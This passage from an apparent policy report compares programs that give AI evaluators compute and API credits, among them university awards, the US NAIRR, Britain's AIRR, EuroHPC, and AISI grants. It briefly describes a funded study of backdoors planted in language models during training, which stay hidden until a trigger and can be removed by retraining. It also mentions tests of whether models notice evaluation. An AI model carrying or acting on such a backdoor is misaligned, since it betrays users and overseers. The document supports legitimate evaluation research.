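The universities ask for more in return than the companies do. HAI requires a final report on results, publications and use of the credits. Toronto asks for a short report and a presentation within two years. Connecticut's researchers had to report within 60 days of the end of the 2026 award period, and those who didn't could lose eligibility for later awards. None of the three programs promises to publish these reports, so recipients are accountable mainly to their university.

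When credits pass through a university, it may also gain the power to cut off access. The Connecticut consortium keeps the credits in central accounts, caps the budget for each award and produces weekly usage reports. Under its 2026 rules, it may change an allocation if spending departs from the plan, or end access for inactivity. It also forbids creating harmful content, which red-teamers often need to elicit.

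The table of contents of those rules lists a section on appeals and grievances, but the text skips from section 7.8 to 7.10. The omission is probably an editing mistake. It still leaves a suspended researcher with no published way to contest the decision, whereas OpenAI's grantees can appeal through a help center.

These programs also don't help evaluators outside the participating institutions. An independent nonprofit can apply for OpenAI's $1,000, but it can't lead a project under the Connecticut or Stanford programs.

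### The gap between award and permission

Even when a company makes the award, the university may have to approve its use. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to do the intended research. To find out what access programs tell researchers about this gap, Lavinda collected 15 programs and kept ten. Three were excluded because they had closed to applications, and the Google and AWS research credits because their pages didn't explicitly mention AI or computing suited to it.

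The final sample consisted of six programs from OpenAI and Anthropic, the awards at Stanford, Toronto and Connecticut, and one US government scheme. Lavinda wrote a ten-item coding guide, tried it on three programs, revised it once and then made no further changes. The two AI-assisted passes used saved copies of the programs' pages, and each was done without access to the other's answers.

Lavinda expected to find many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that a researcher couldn't complete alone and that the program didn't list as eligibility conditions. Both passes found only three across all ten programs. Nine programs stated at least one condition for applying. They gave less information about what happened after an award. Six gave no duration, and seven reported no measure of use or outcomes.

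The study found few hidden prerequisites, but Lavinda counted a step only if the program's own published procedure demanded it. A university's rule that its computing office must approve new software doesn't appear on Anthropic's website, so the study couldn't count it. The result shows that providers seldom hide steps of their own, but we can infer little from it about how many steps universities add.

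To measure how far the two passes agreed, Lavinda used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of programs on which the passes agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each pass used each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The passes agreed for five of the ten programs on whether a researcher could use an award without further action by the institution. Chance alone would produce agreement on about three, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.28.

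Agreement was similarly weak on who is responsible for how people use the access (kappa 0.36). It was weaker on the number of eligibility conditions (0.23), with one pass counting 54 and the other 37. Lavinda attributes most of that difference to multi-part application forms, which a coder could count as one condition or several. Kappa was 0.41 for hidden prerequisites because both passes found three but placed one of them in different programs.

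Lavinda reports that eight or nine of the ten programs, depending on the pass, didn't clearly show that recipients could use an award independently of their institution. Most of these programs were counted because their wording was vague. In the first pass, six of the eight were "unclear," one was a possible problem and one was a definite problem. The second pass found no definite problems.

Perfect agreement between the two passes doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Both recorded no duration for Stanford's and Connecticut's awards. But Stanford HAI's page for the 2026 call, which closed three days before Lavinda saved the sources, gives a one-year term, and Connecticut's 2026 rules give an end date of December 31. The passes may have worked from different pages or earlier wording. A careful applicant could probably find a duration for more than four of the ten programs.

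It also seems inconsistent to count Stanford among the seven programs with no measure of use or outcomes, since it requires a report on results. Toronto and Connecticut were counted as having such measures in both passes. If Stanford should be too, all three university-run programs in the sample ask what came of their awards, which supports the idea that universities hold recipients to account more than companies do.

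### One researcher's wait

The study's only direct evidence of a delay is Lavinda's own 18-day wait for permission to use a 25-seat scientific workspace. In its policy, the university required a review even for free tools and promised that vendor management would route each request for validation.

Lavinda proposed that supervised students use the workspace with scientific literature, public datasets and other unrestricted material, and explicitly excluded confidential research data. Lavinda asked whether this complied with the policy and whether an approval process existed. The only response was an automated ticket. The provider could therefore count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, although nobody had authorized the research.

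One case shows that this can happen to a researcher who follows the rules at a university with a detailed AI policy, but it doesn't show why it happened here. Lavinda was a party to the case, chose it because it illustrated the problem, and withheld the original policy and ticket to avoid identifying the university. The starting date comes from Lavinda's own account because the saved screenshots don't show it.

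The wait was at least 18 days, because the observation ended before the university answered. That isn't especially long for these programs, since AWS typically takes 90 to 120 days to review an application. The university may have been working on the request, and Lavinda doesn't claim that it refused permission or that any employee acted improperly. The more serious complaint is that the policy had no deadline, no named decision-maker and no way to escalate a request.

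Toronto's Claude award was the only program in which neither pass found a gap between award and use, probably because the university's own institute runs the competition, puts the credits directly into the winners' accounts and adds no terms of its own. The institute advises winners to check the university's guidelines on generative AI and sensitive data, so some projects may still need approval. Toronto planned to announce its results in October, after the study ended, so both passes were based on the published rules, and nobody yet knew how quickly the winners would start work.

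### Measuring use as well as awards

Lavinda proposes that programs report five things:

- the share of awards that recipients actually use
- the time between an award and its first substantive use
- whether the recipient's institution has cleared the planned work, is still deciding, or doesn't need to
- whether the work is still active after a fixed period, such as 90 days
- who is responsible for added users, restrictions on data and running the account

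A company that supplies API credits could use its billing records to see when recipients first used the credits and whether they stayed active. It would have to ask recipients about institutional clearance, which takes one question on a form. These figures would show whether Lavinda's wait was unusual and would be more informative than the number of seats a company has given away.

The 90-day measure has to be applied carefully to evaluators because their spending is uneven. A program that treats a period of low spending as failure might cut off a study just before it begins. Asking evaluators whether they finished the planned tests and published the results would be better.

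## The US National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of supercomputers, cloud machines, datasets and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it with help from other federal agencies and companies that donate computing time and credits. An evaluator can request OpenAI credits, Azure machines and time on a government supercomputer through one website, instead of applying to each company's own grant program.

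### From pilot to operations center

In a 2020 law, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study the resource's feasibility. The task force started work in June 2021 and recommended building the resource in phases. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, and NSF planned to run it for two years as a "proof of concept."

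FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reported that the pilot kept running after President Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" organization to operate NAIRR. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NAIRR's trainers were still teaching people how to apply that month.

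In September 2026 NSF announced a successor to the NAIRR pilot, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The center will run a single web portal, coordinate the organizations that supply resources, train and help users, and gradually take over work that other teams did during the pilot. It must also set up a forum where users elect a chair and board, which could help evaluators who have trouble with a supplier's terms.

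The award averages $7 million a year, and none of it buys computing time for researchers. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out paying the center to do research, buy or operate the main hardware, or run competitions for new resources. Separate government awards fund the supercomputers, and access to closed models still depends on donations. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months. Continued funding depends on that performance, NAIRR's priorities and whether NSF has the money.

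NSF pays for the operations center from its normal budget, it told FedScoop (*NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*). In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for a separate program, State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will expand access to computing outside the national centers. The operations center will coordinate with that program.

### The bill in Congress

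Congress hasn't given NAIRR a permanent legal basis. The latest attempt, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year and publish an annual report on it. Two senators from each party introduced the bill on April 29, 2026. A similar bill has been before the House since 2025. NAIRR still had no permanent status when MeriTalk covered the new center in September.

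The Senate bill would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but it doesn't specify how much funding NAIRR would get. It would allow NAIRR to charge fees, as long as there was also a free tier "based on available funds and anticipated costs and demand." Nonprofits could still apply, so independent evaluators wouldn't be excluded, but they might have to pay when funding is short.

FedScoop described the bill as offering "structured access to AI models," which normally means letting researchers study a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. The text introduced in April doesn't contain that phrase. It lists models among the resources NAIRR must provide but doesn't specify which models or how much access, so NAIRR could meet the requirement with open-weight models alone.

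### What the companies pledged

The table shows the pledges from NSF's list that matter most to evaluators. The last column shows how NAIRR presented each company's resources in January 2026, according to the training slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

| Donor | Pledge | Earmark | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts | Available |
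| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions | OpenAI listed, this offer not shown separately |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change | Available |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to models | None stated | Available |
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud | None stated | DGX Cloud on pause |
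| Amazon | AWS credits for at least 20 research projects | Building, training and deploying models | AWS on pause |
| Google | Notebook licenses and a partnership on competitions and red-teaming | None stated | Google Cloud on pause |

OpenAI's first pledge is unusually good for evaluators because it sets money aside for research that may embarrass OpenAI. It is worth as much as a thousand of OpenAI's largest research grants. Anthropic earmarked its original pledge for climate research, so researchers couldn't use it to test Claude's safety unless the test related to climate. The 2026 slides list Anthropic without mentioning this condition, so it may have changed.

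The dollar figures probably overstate what the gifts cost the donors. OpenAI sets the price of its own tokens, and if it normally sells them at a profit, a million dollars' worth costs it less than that to supply. The figures are still a fair estimate of what an evaluator saves.

Some smaller donors also offered resources that evaluators can use. Hugging Face pledged 100 grants of computing time for model evaluation and other purposes. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trustworthiness, and MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, offered its testing platform.

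The same three cloud services were already on pause in September 2025, according to Michael and Middelkoop (2025) in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Neither set of slides gives a reason. The companies may have given all they promised, since Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warned applicants that some resources might become unavailable as projects used them up, though "on pause" suggests that someone hoped the services would return.

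DGX Cloud accounted for 80 percent of NVIDIA's pledge, so it was a large part of the donated computing. A group that had built its tests around Amazon's machines would have had to move those tests to Azure or a government system. That can take weeks of engineering, and the group would then have to check that the move hadn't changed its results.

### Applying for resources

Applicants must work through an eligible organization in the United States, though most resources don't require US citizenship. Universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply, as can startups and small businesses with federal grants, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an advantage for independent nonprofits, which can't lead projects under the Stanford and Connecticut programs. The research must involve AI, and the applicant needs an institutional email address.

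To compare OpenAI's newest model with an open-weight one, the medical group would ask for OpenAI credits for the first and GPU-hours for the second. In January 2026 the government's machines included DeltaAI, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has 456 NVIDIA H100 chips. HELM needed at most 4,200 GPU-hours for any one open model in 2022, which all of DeltaAI could supply in under ten hours.

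Evaluators who don't know how much compute they need can do trial runs in a start-up project before they ask for more. A start-up project lasts up to three months and uses one resource. The application is an online form with an optional page of explanation, and NAIRR reviews it within two weeks.

A full proposal can be up to three pages long and covers the research goal, the resources required, the help needed from staff, and the team's experience. NAIRR's 2024 guidance set no upper limit on requests, but applicants have to justify the amount, and the trainers tell them to show their calculations.

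Michael and Middelkoop give an example of an excellent request, which is for $16,000 in OpenAI credits over 12 months. The request is based on an estimated 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, at $5 and $15 per million. That comes to $1,375 a month, although the example gives $1,335. The project would use the model to answer questions from visitors to a public data website, not evaluate it.

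The example does show the scale of request that NAIRR considers reasonable. The request is 16 times OpenAI's maximum research grant, and OpenAI's million dollars would cover about 62 requests of that size. Another sample request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 at the assumed price of $4 an hour. By comparison, Google's research award is at most $5,000.

At least two reviewers read each full proposal. They consider whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team is ready to start and needs the resources it requested. They also look for experience with similar work at a similar scale. This prevents waste, but it favors groups that already have computing resources, and the start-up projects only partly make up for that.

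NAIRR reviews proposals about once a month, with a deadline on the 15th. The estimated wait for a decision has grown. Argonne promised a decision by the end of the same month, NAIRR's 2024 guidance gave the end of the following month, and the 2026 slides gave a limit of three months. Setting up access then takes one to three weeks. A group that applied in mid-October might start in early February, about a month later than under OpenAI's own program.

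Full awards last up to 12 months, twice as long as in the first round in 2024. Unlike OpenAI's grantees, researchers who run short can apply for a supplement to an existing award. Researchers can also hold several projects at once, so a group could in principle use credits for one study and GPU-hours for another.

NAIRR doesn't pay for anyone's time. It expects applicants to have other funding for the research itself, so a small nonprofit could win 50,000 GPU-hours and have no staff to use them.

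### Reports and publication

NAIRR requires short progress reports and a final report. Under the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, researchers had to submit about two paragraphs after one month, about two more after three months, and a three-page report at the end.

NAIRR's publication rules are better for evaluators than those of the companies' own programs. Under the first call, "all project results must be open and publishable," and the 2026 slides still require researchers to make their products openly available. OpenAI welcomes publications but may take unspecified "appropriate actions" over papers on misuse.

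NAIRR's website also lists each project's leader, title, abstract and allocated resources. Outsiders can therefore see which topics won support and who is testing models with whose credits, which they can't see for OpenAI's own program. They still can't see the rejected proposals. A company can also use the list to read the abstract of a study of its model months before the paper appears.

NSF tracks how much of the donated resources researchers use. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported that 80 percent of partner resources were "engaged and being utilized." Antypas ran the NSF office in charge of NAIRR, and the office presumably got this figure from the suppliers' usage data. The figure could mean that researchers were using 80 percent of all the donated resources, or that they were using some of what 80 percent of the donors had offered.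 It also doesn't show whether researchers finished their studies.

### When the resource belongs to a company

After the review, a committee matches the successful proposals to resources. Every supplier, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. It can change the amount of a resource a project receives or move the project to another resource if the reviewers suggest it or supplies are short.

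Applicants who want only government resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from private partners. A group testing Meta's open-weight Llama models on a government supercomputer could therefore keep its plan from Meta until NAIRR posted the abstract. A group that needs donated access to GPT-6.2 cannot make this request, and the company it wants to test will have a representative present when the committee allocates the credits.

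The slides don't specify whether a company can refuse a project that the reviewers recommended. In practice it probably can, because the gifts are voluntary, suppliers may set their own eligibility rules, and NAIRR considers those rules when it assigns projects. A company that disliked a proposal could avoid criticizing its science by saying that the project didn't meet its rules or that the credits had run out, and the applicant would have trouble proving otherwise. These documents contain no example of such a refusal, but they don't rule one out.

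Company terms very likely still apply after a NAIRR award. According to NSF's list, Meta will support research on Llama "consistent with applicable model licenses," and NAIRR's guidance leaves privacy and security to each supplier. OpenAI's general services agreement forbids customers to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations, which is roughly what red-teaming involves, and NAIRR's guidance doesn't offer an exemption. A red-teamer with NAIRR credits should therefore get OpenAI's written permission, as if the credits had come directly from the company.

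Microsoft's Azure credits are another way to use OpenAI's models. They may suit an evaluator who would rather not ask OpenAI, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. For its largest machines, Microsoft prefers projects that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. That suits people who train models better than evaluators, who use GPUs unevenly.

Some companies also offer what NAIRR calls Deep Partnerships, in which they work closely with selected researchers. This help may be valuable to a scientist who has never used a particular chip. It would be a poor arrangement for someone evaluating the partner's own model, because that person, like Anthropic's fellows, wouldn't count as independent.

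### Projects that test models

Evaluation was a priority when NAIRR started. The first call favored work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and gave testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems as its first example. By September 2025 NAIRR had rewritten its focus areas, most of which now concern using AI for science, building open tools and training people. One area still includes improving AI's "interpretability, security and trust," but the word "safety" no longer appears. The trainers still give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work.

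One project Antypas highlighted, led by Vivek Srikumar at the University of Utah, studies the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. The usual worry is that a compressed model will do about as well as the original on a standard test but do worse on unusual questions or refuse fewer dangerous requests. Researchers have to give the same questions to the original and to several compressed versions to check this, which multiplies the number of runs.

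Another project, led by Jeff Bilmes at the University of Washington, concerns backdoors, which are hidden flaws that somebody plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Developers can try to remove the flaw with further training. According to the project's title, how well this works depends on the objective the model was first trained on. If so, a repair that succeeds on one model may fail on another, so evaluators need to test it on several.

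Both are good uses of public computing. They need the models' weights because Srikumar's group has to compress the models, and testing a repair means retraining a model that has a backdoor. NAIRR can support evaluators doing such work without the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic. NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets scientists examine and alter the internal activity of very large models. It helps groups that have the skill for this work but lack the hardware.

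An NSF official chose these two projects as highlights, so they don't show how much of NAIRR's computing goes to evaluation or how many people have used OpenAI's million dollars to test OpenAI's models.

### Who gets access

NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, reaching all 50 states. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. By Lavinda's standards, these figures count awards and don't show that the recipients used the resources.

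Applicants seem to have a fairly good chance of approval. In April 2025 Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, an approval rate of a little under 60 percent. Some requests may still have been pending, so the true rate could have been higher. Antypas also counted 266 projects with resources from government agencies and 172 with resources from industry, and some had both. Industry's contributions were therefore a big part of the pilot, but the pilot could have continued most kinds of work without them.

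*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Even a modest NAIRR award would be a big improvement for these researchers.

It is less clear whether NAIRR reaches the people who need it most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, which do the most research, made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. But those figures cover 2014 to 2023, before NAIRR opened in January 2024. They describe the older system, which supplied many of NAIRR's machines and some of its practices, such as asking for experience at a similar scale. NAIRR may have done better, since it promises equal access regardless of an institution's size. A breakdown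 of its 900 teams by type of institution would show whether it has, and should be fairly easy to produce from the project list on its website.

### Public selection and donated models

When OpenAI runs its own grant program, it sets the priorities, reads the proposals, supplies the credits and enforces the rules. Under NAIRR, it still supplies the credits and enforces the rules, but it doesn't set the priorities or read the proposals. As with Stanford's credits, the reviewers have less reason than the donor to mind an unwelcome result. Some researchers have suggested NAIRR as a gatekeeper for safety research on closed models.

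OpenAI can still let its gift lapse or suspend an account. It also decides what to give, which may be its most important power, because reviewers can't award access that nobody has donated. For example, a safety researcher would have got nothing from Anthropic's original pledge, however fair the review.

Public selection also makes researchers dependent on the government. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated many research grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, and Government Executive reports that some of them dealt with deepfake detection. These grants were not NAIRR awards, but NAIRR expects applicants to have funding from elsewhere, so a group that studies bias in language models could lose the money for its researchers' salaries even if it kept its GPU-hours. NAIRR's change of focus areas is a milder example of this dependence,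 since a topic that fitted the main priority in 2024 might now fit only part of one area.

NAIRR seems to be the best arrangement so far for US evaluators of open-weight models. Evaluators can run the models on government machines, keep their plans from the developer at first, and publish whatever they find. For closed models, NAIRR is better than applying to the developer, but by less than the public review process suggests.

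NSF could narrow the difference by buying API credits, as Connecticut does, instead of waiting for gifts. OpenAI's whole pledge for safety and evaluation research was worth $1 million, one thirty-fifth of the operations center's award. That award excludes such purchases, so NSF would have to find the money elsewhere. OpenAI could still suspend an account that broke its rules, but as a customer with a contract, NSF could ask for terms that an individual researcher can't get, such as permission to red-team and notice before a suspension.

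## Public AI computing for researchers in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union give researchers time on supercomputers bought largely with public money, whereas the US scheme relies partly on donations from companies. Evaluators can use these supercomputers without asking a model's developer for anything, but they can run only models whose weights they can download.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

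The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives free computing time to researchers and smaller companies in the UK. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. The other original machine, Dawn at Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). In October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine built with AMD. Isambard-AI is probably the better choice for evaluators whose software already runs on Nvidia chips.

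The Gateway route is the simplest way to get access. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months to researchers in universities, companies and other organizations. A member of the delivery team reads each application and considers what is new about the project's use of AI, who will benefit from the results, and whether the project supports government priorities. The medical group could cite "an NHS fit for the future," one of the government's six missions, but a group studying whether models notice that they are being tested would find it harder to show a link to those priorities.

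UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. If there isn't enough computing time for the top tier, it chooses partly at random, giving priority to people who haven't used AIRR before. Some applicants in the middle tier may also be chosen. Like OpenAI's lottery for free subscriptions, the random selection limits officials' control over who is chosen, though they still assign each application to a tier.

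UKRI awards computing time every two weeks and aims to provide access within a month of the application. It won't delay a project's start once it has made the award, so a group should finish writing its test before applying. A group that uses more than 90 percent of its time can ask once for an additional 50 percent of the original amount.

The award doesn't include money. Businesses and other non-academic organizations have to show that they are spending their own money on the project, but universities don't. For a small organization doing a feasibility study or industrial research, the computing can make up at most 70 percent of the project's costs. At the assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, a full award is worth $40,000, so a small nonprofit would have to contribute about $17,000, though UKRI may value its computing differently.

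### What 10,000 GPU-hours could test

Suppose the medical group wins a full Gateway award and wants to test an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, storing them takes 11 chips, and using 16 leaves room for the model's working memory. The award would keep 16 chips running for 625 hours, or 26 days.

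The number of tests then depends on how fast the model produces text. Assume that the 16 chips together produce 2,000 tokens a second while answering many questions at once. Over the whole award, that comes to:

625 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000 tokens = 4.5 billion tokens

If each pass of the group's 1,000-question test takes 2 million output tokens, the award would cover 2,250 passes, ignoring the short time the model needs to read the questions. OpenAI's $1,000 grant covers eleven passes on GPT-6.2 Astra.

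The assumed speed is the least certain part of this estimate. A well-tuned setup could be several times faster, and a beginner's several times slower. The group would also lose hours to loading the model and repeating failed runs. But even a tenth of the estimate, 225 passes, would let the group run three models of this size 66 times each, which is about what one comparison of coding agents needed to detect a very small gap.

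Agents would use up the award faster. If an agent works in 50 steps, generates 1,000 tokens at each, and runs at only 500 tokens a second because the records are long and the chips sit idle while it uses its tools, the award would cover 22,500 attempts. A benchmark of 500 tasks with five attempts at each takes 2,500 attempts, so the group could test nine models or settings, which is a lot of evaluation for an application that one official reads.

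### Larger awards and the cloud pilot

Small and medium-sized organizations can also apply for Rapid Access, which offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. It is meant for developing AI products before they go on sale, so a company building an evaluation tool would fit better than one that only wants to publish scores.

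The biggest awards come from occasional calls. The latest, *AI open access call* (2026), closed on July 17 and offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI. The government set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what the machine's chips could supply in a year running nonstop. The call covered areas such as medical research, fusion energy, materials and "AI for scientific discovery." An evaluator would probably have applied under the last area, which includes developing new algorithms and software.

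Each applicant to this call had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. UKRI assigned the proposals so that reviewers couldn't improve their own ranking by marking down others. However, a physicist who wants a million GPU-hours to model a fusion reactor may not see why an evaluator would run a benchmark 66 times. The government can also pause a project's access when it needs the machine for urgent national work, which would be a particular problem for an evaluator trying to test a new model before its successor appears.

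In July 2026 the government also tried cloud credits through the Hartree Centre, a public computing center. The *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 each to spend with approved cloud companies. Only small and medium-sized businesses could apply, and they had one week. The center also offered help from software engineers, which smaller evaluators may need as much as the computing.

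If too many businesses applied, the government would filter the applications and then hold a ballot. Unsuccessful applicants would get no individual feedback, although the government expected them to take part in surveys and interviews about the pilot. It planned to wait until it had selected the winners before telling them which providers and services they could use, so a company that wanted to test a closed model through a cloud service couldn't know when it applied whether the credits would cover it.

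### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is the EU body that buys supercomputers with member states and allocates the EU's share of their computing time. That share is 35 to 50 percent of a machine's capacity, depending on its class, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. EuroHPC JU (2026) reported that by February 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI Factories. An AI Factory is a support center built around a supercomputer, with staff who help companies and researchers use it.

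The table shows the main ways to get access. Most of the deadlines and durations come from *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center. A node is one computer within a supercomputer and usually holds several AI chips.

| Route | Intended users | Size of award | Duration | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and new users | Small | Up to 3 months | 2 working days |
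| Fast Lane | Small companies and startups | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Industry | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 1 year | Two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours in 2025 | 6 months | 1 month after deadline |
| Development | People writing and improving code | Small | 1 year | Up to 3 weeks |
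| Regular | All fields | Large | 1 year | 4 months after deadline |

A university group would normally apply through AI for Science, whose last deadline of 2026 is December 11. Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, and successful proposals receive computing time in the order they were submitted, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Projects that already have EU research funding skip this review and have priority, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). A group without such funding may therefore pass the review and still find that the most popular machines are full.

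The awards can be large. A researcher writing as vantuan5644 reports in *EuroHPC Compute Grant* that a team won 60,000 node-hours over six months on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg, and estimates their commercial value at about $300,000. With four GPUs per node, that would be 240,000 GPU-hours, equal to 24 full Gateway awards, though on older chips.

A startup that evaluates models can get computing time sooner than a university can. Under *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, EuroHPC JU promises a decision within four working days on requests for up to 50,000 GPU-hours. The policy also reserved up to 30 percent of the EU's computing time for industry and up to 25 percent for AI in science. A public university that wants to check a model for the public's benefit might reasonably think it should have priority instead.

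EuroHPC JU also offers the misleadingly named Benchmark Access, which lets researchers test how well their own code runs on a supercomputer before they ask for more time (*Call for Proposals for Benchmark Access*, 2025). The evaluator could use it to measure how fast an open-weight model runs, but not to run the full evaluation. That measurement would replace the weakest assumption in the worked example.

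Computing time on EuroHPC machines is free, and eligibility extends well beyond the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Norway, Israel, Tunisia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the eligible countries for machines acquired before 2020. A British group can therefore apply to both the British and European schemes.

EuroHPC users must acknowledge the computing time in their publications, contribute to events that publicize results, and submit a final report. EuroHPC describes its access as being for open science, with results that anyone can read. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the terms of the grant that paid for Isambard-AI, similarly requires the university to make reasonable efforts to have users share useful results with the public, though users keep the intellectual property. Evaluators want to publish anyway, so these duties suit them.

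Bristol's terms also forbid commercial use, which seems to conflict with offering Rapid Access for products on their way to market. A company that sells evaluations should ask UKRI which rule applies before using the machine.

### Closed models still need an API

The medical group could use a public machine to trace a wrong dose through an open-weight model's internal activity. But researchers can't run GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude on either scheme's machines, and the awards of computer time don't pay for API use.

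This may not matter much for a simple test, since five passes on Astra would cost $420. The agent benchmark's 2,500 attempts, however, would cost over $25,000 in input tokens alone at full price, and a British university with a Gateway award would have to find that money elsewhere. The supercomputer could help a little by running an open-weight model to grade the closed model's answers. But a group that relies entirely on public machines will learn most about the models it can download, which may not be the ones patients use.

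### The AI Security Institute's grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has offered grants that combine money with computing. The largest program is the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. First-round grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and the money could pay salaries.

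AWS pledged up to £5 million in cloud credits at the project's launch, according to the government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply computing resources. The project now says it can offer API credits as well as cloud computing, but it doesn't say whose models the credits cover. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, governments and charities.

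This mix of donors complicates the choice of projects. AISI's researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which a separate panel then assessed. But each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The guidance doesn't prevent a developer from scoring a proposal to test its own model. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* raised a broader concern that relying heavily on companies puts the program's independence in question. The panel and the public money reduce this problem, but AISI could largely remove it by barring funders from scoring proposals that concern their own products.

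The terms on publication are also vague. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results. An evaluator should settle the publication terms before signing. Recipients own what they create but must give the project a free, worldwide license to use it. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit needs enough cash to start work before the first payment.

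Applications are closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits worldwide for work including evaluations. AISI could add computing case by case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. AISI's staff have priority access to leading models, and the institute takes part in joint tests with other governments' institutes, but grant recipients don't automatically get the same access.

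### Competing with science and training

The terms of Isambard-AI's grant put AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and list AISI, under an earlier name, as a user. The calls for outside researchers have had other priorities. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) sought work in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security. The 2026 call concentrated on science. Gateway is more flexible. Its examples of suitable work include making algorithms resistant to attack and detecting bias, but it doesn't reserve time for evaluation.

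Evaluators in the EU are in much the same position. AI for Science mentions "ethical Artificial Intelligence" but is intended for research that uses AI models in its workflow, while the AI Factories exist largely to help Europeans develop large models. An evaluation can qualify, but it competes with drug discovery and model training. Even the Alignment Project was mainly for finding ways to make AI safer, though Research Connect's funding listing, *AISI Alignment Project*, includes "benchmark design and evaluation" among its research areas.

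Reserving some time for evaluation would take little away from other users. A hundred full Gateway awards a year would total a million GPU-hours, about 2 percent of Isambard-AI's theoretical capacity.

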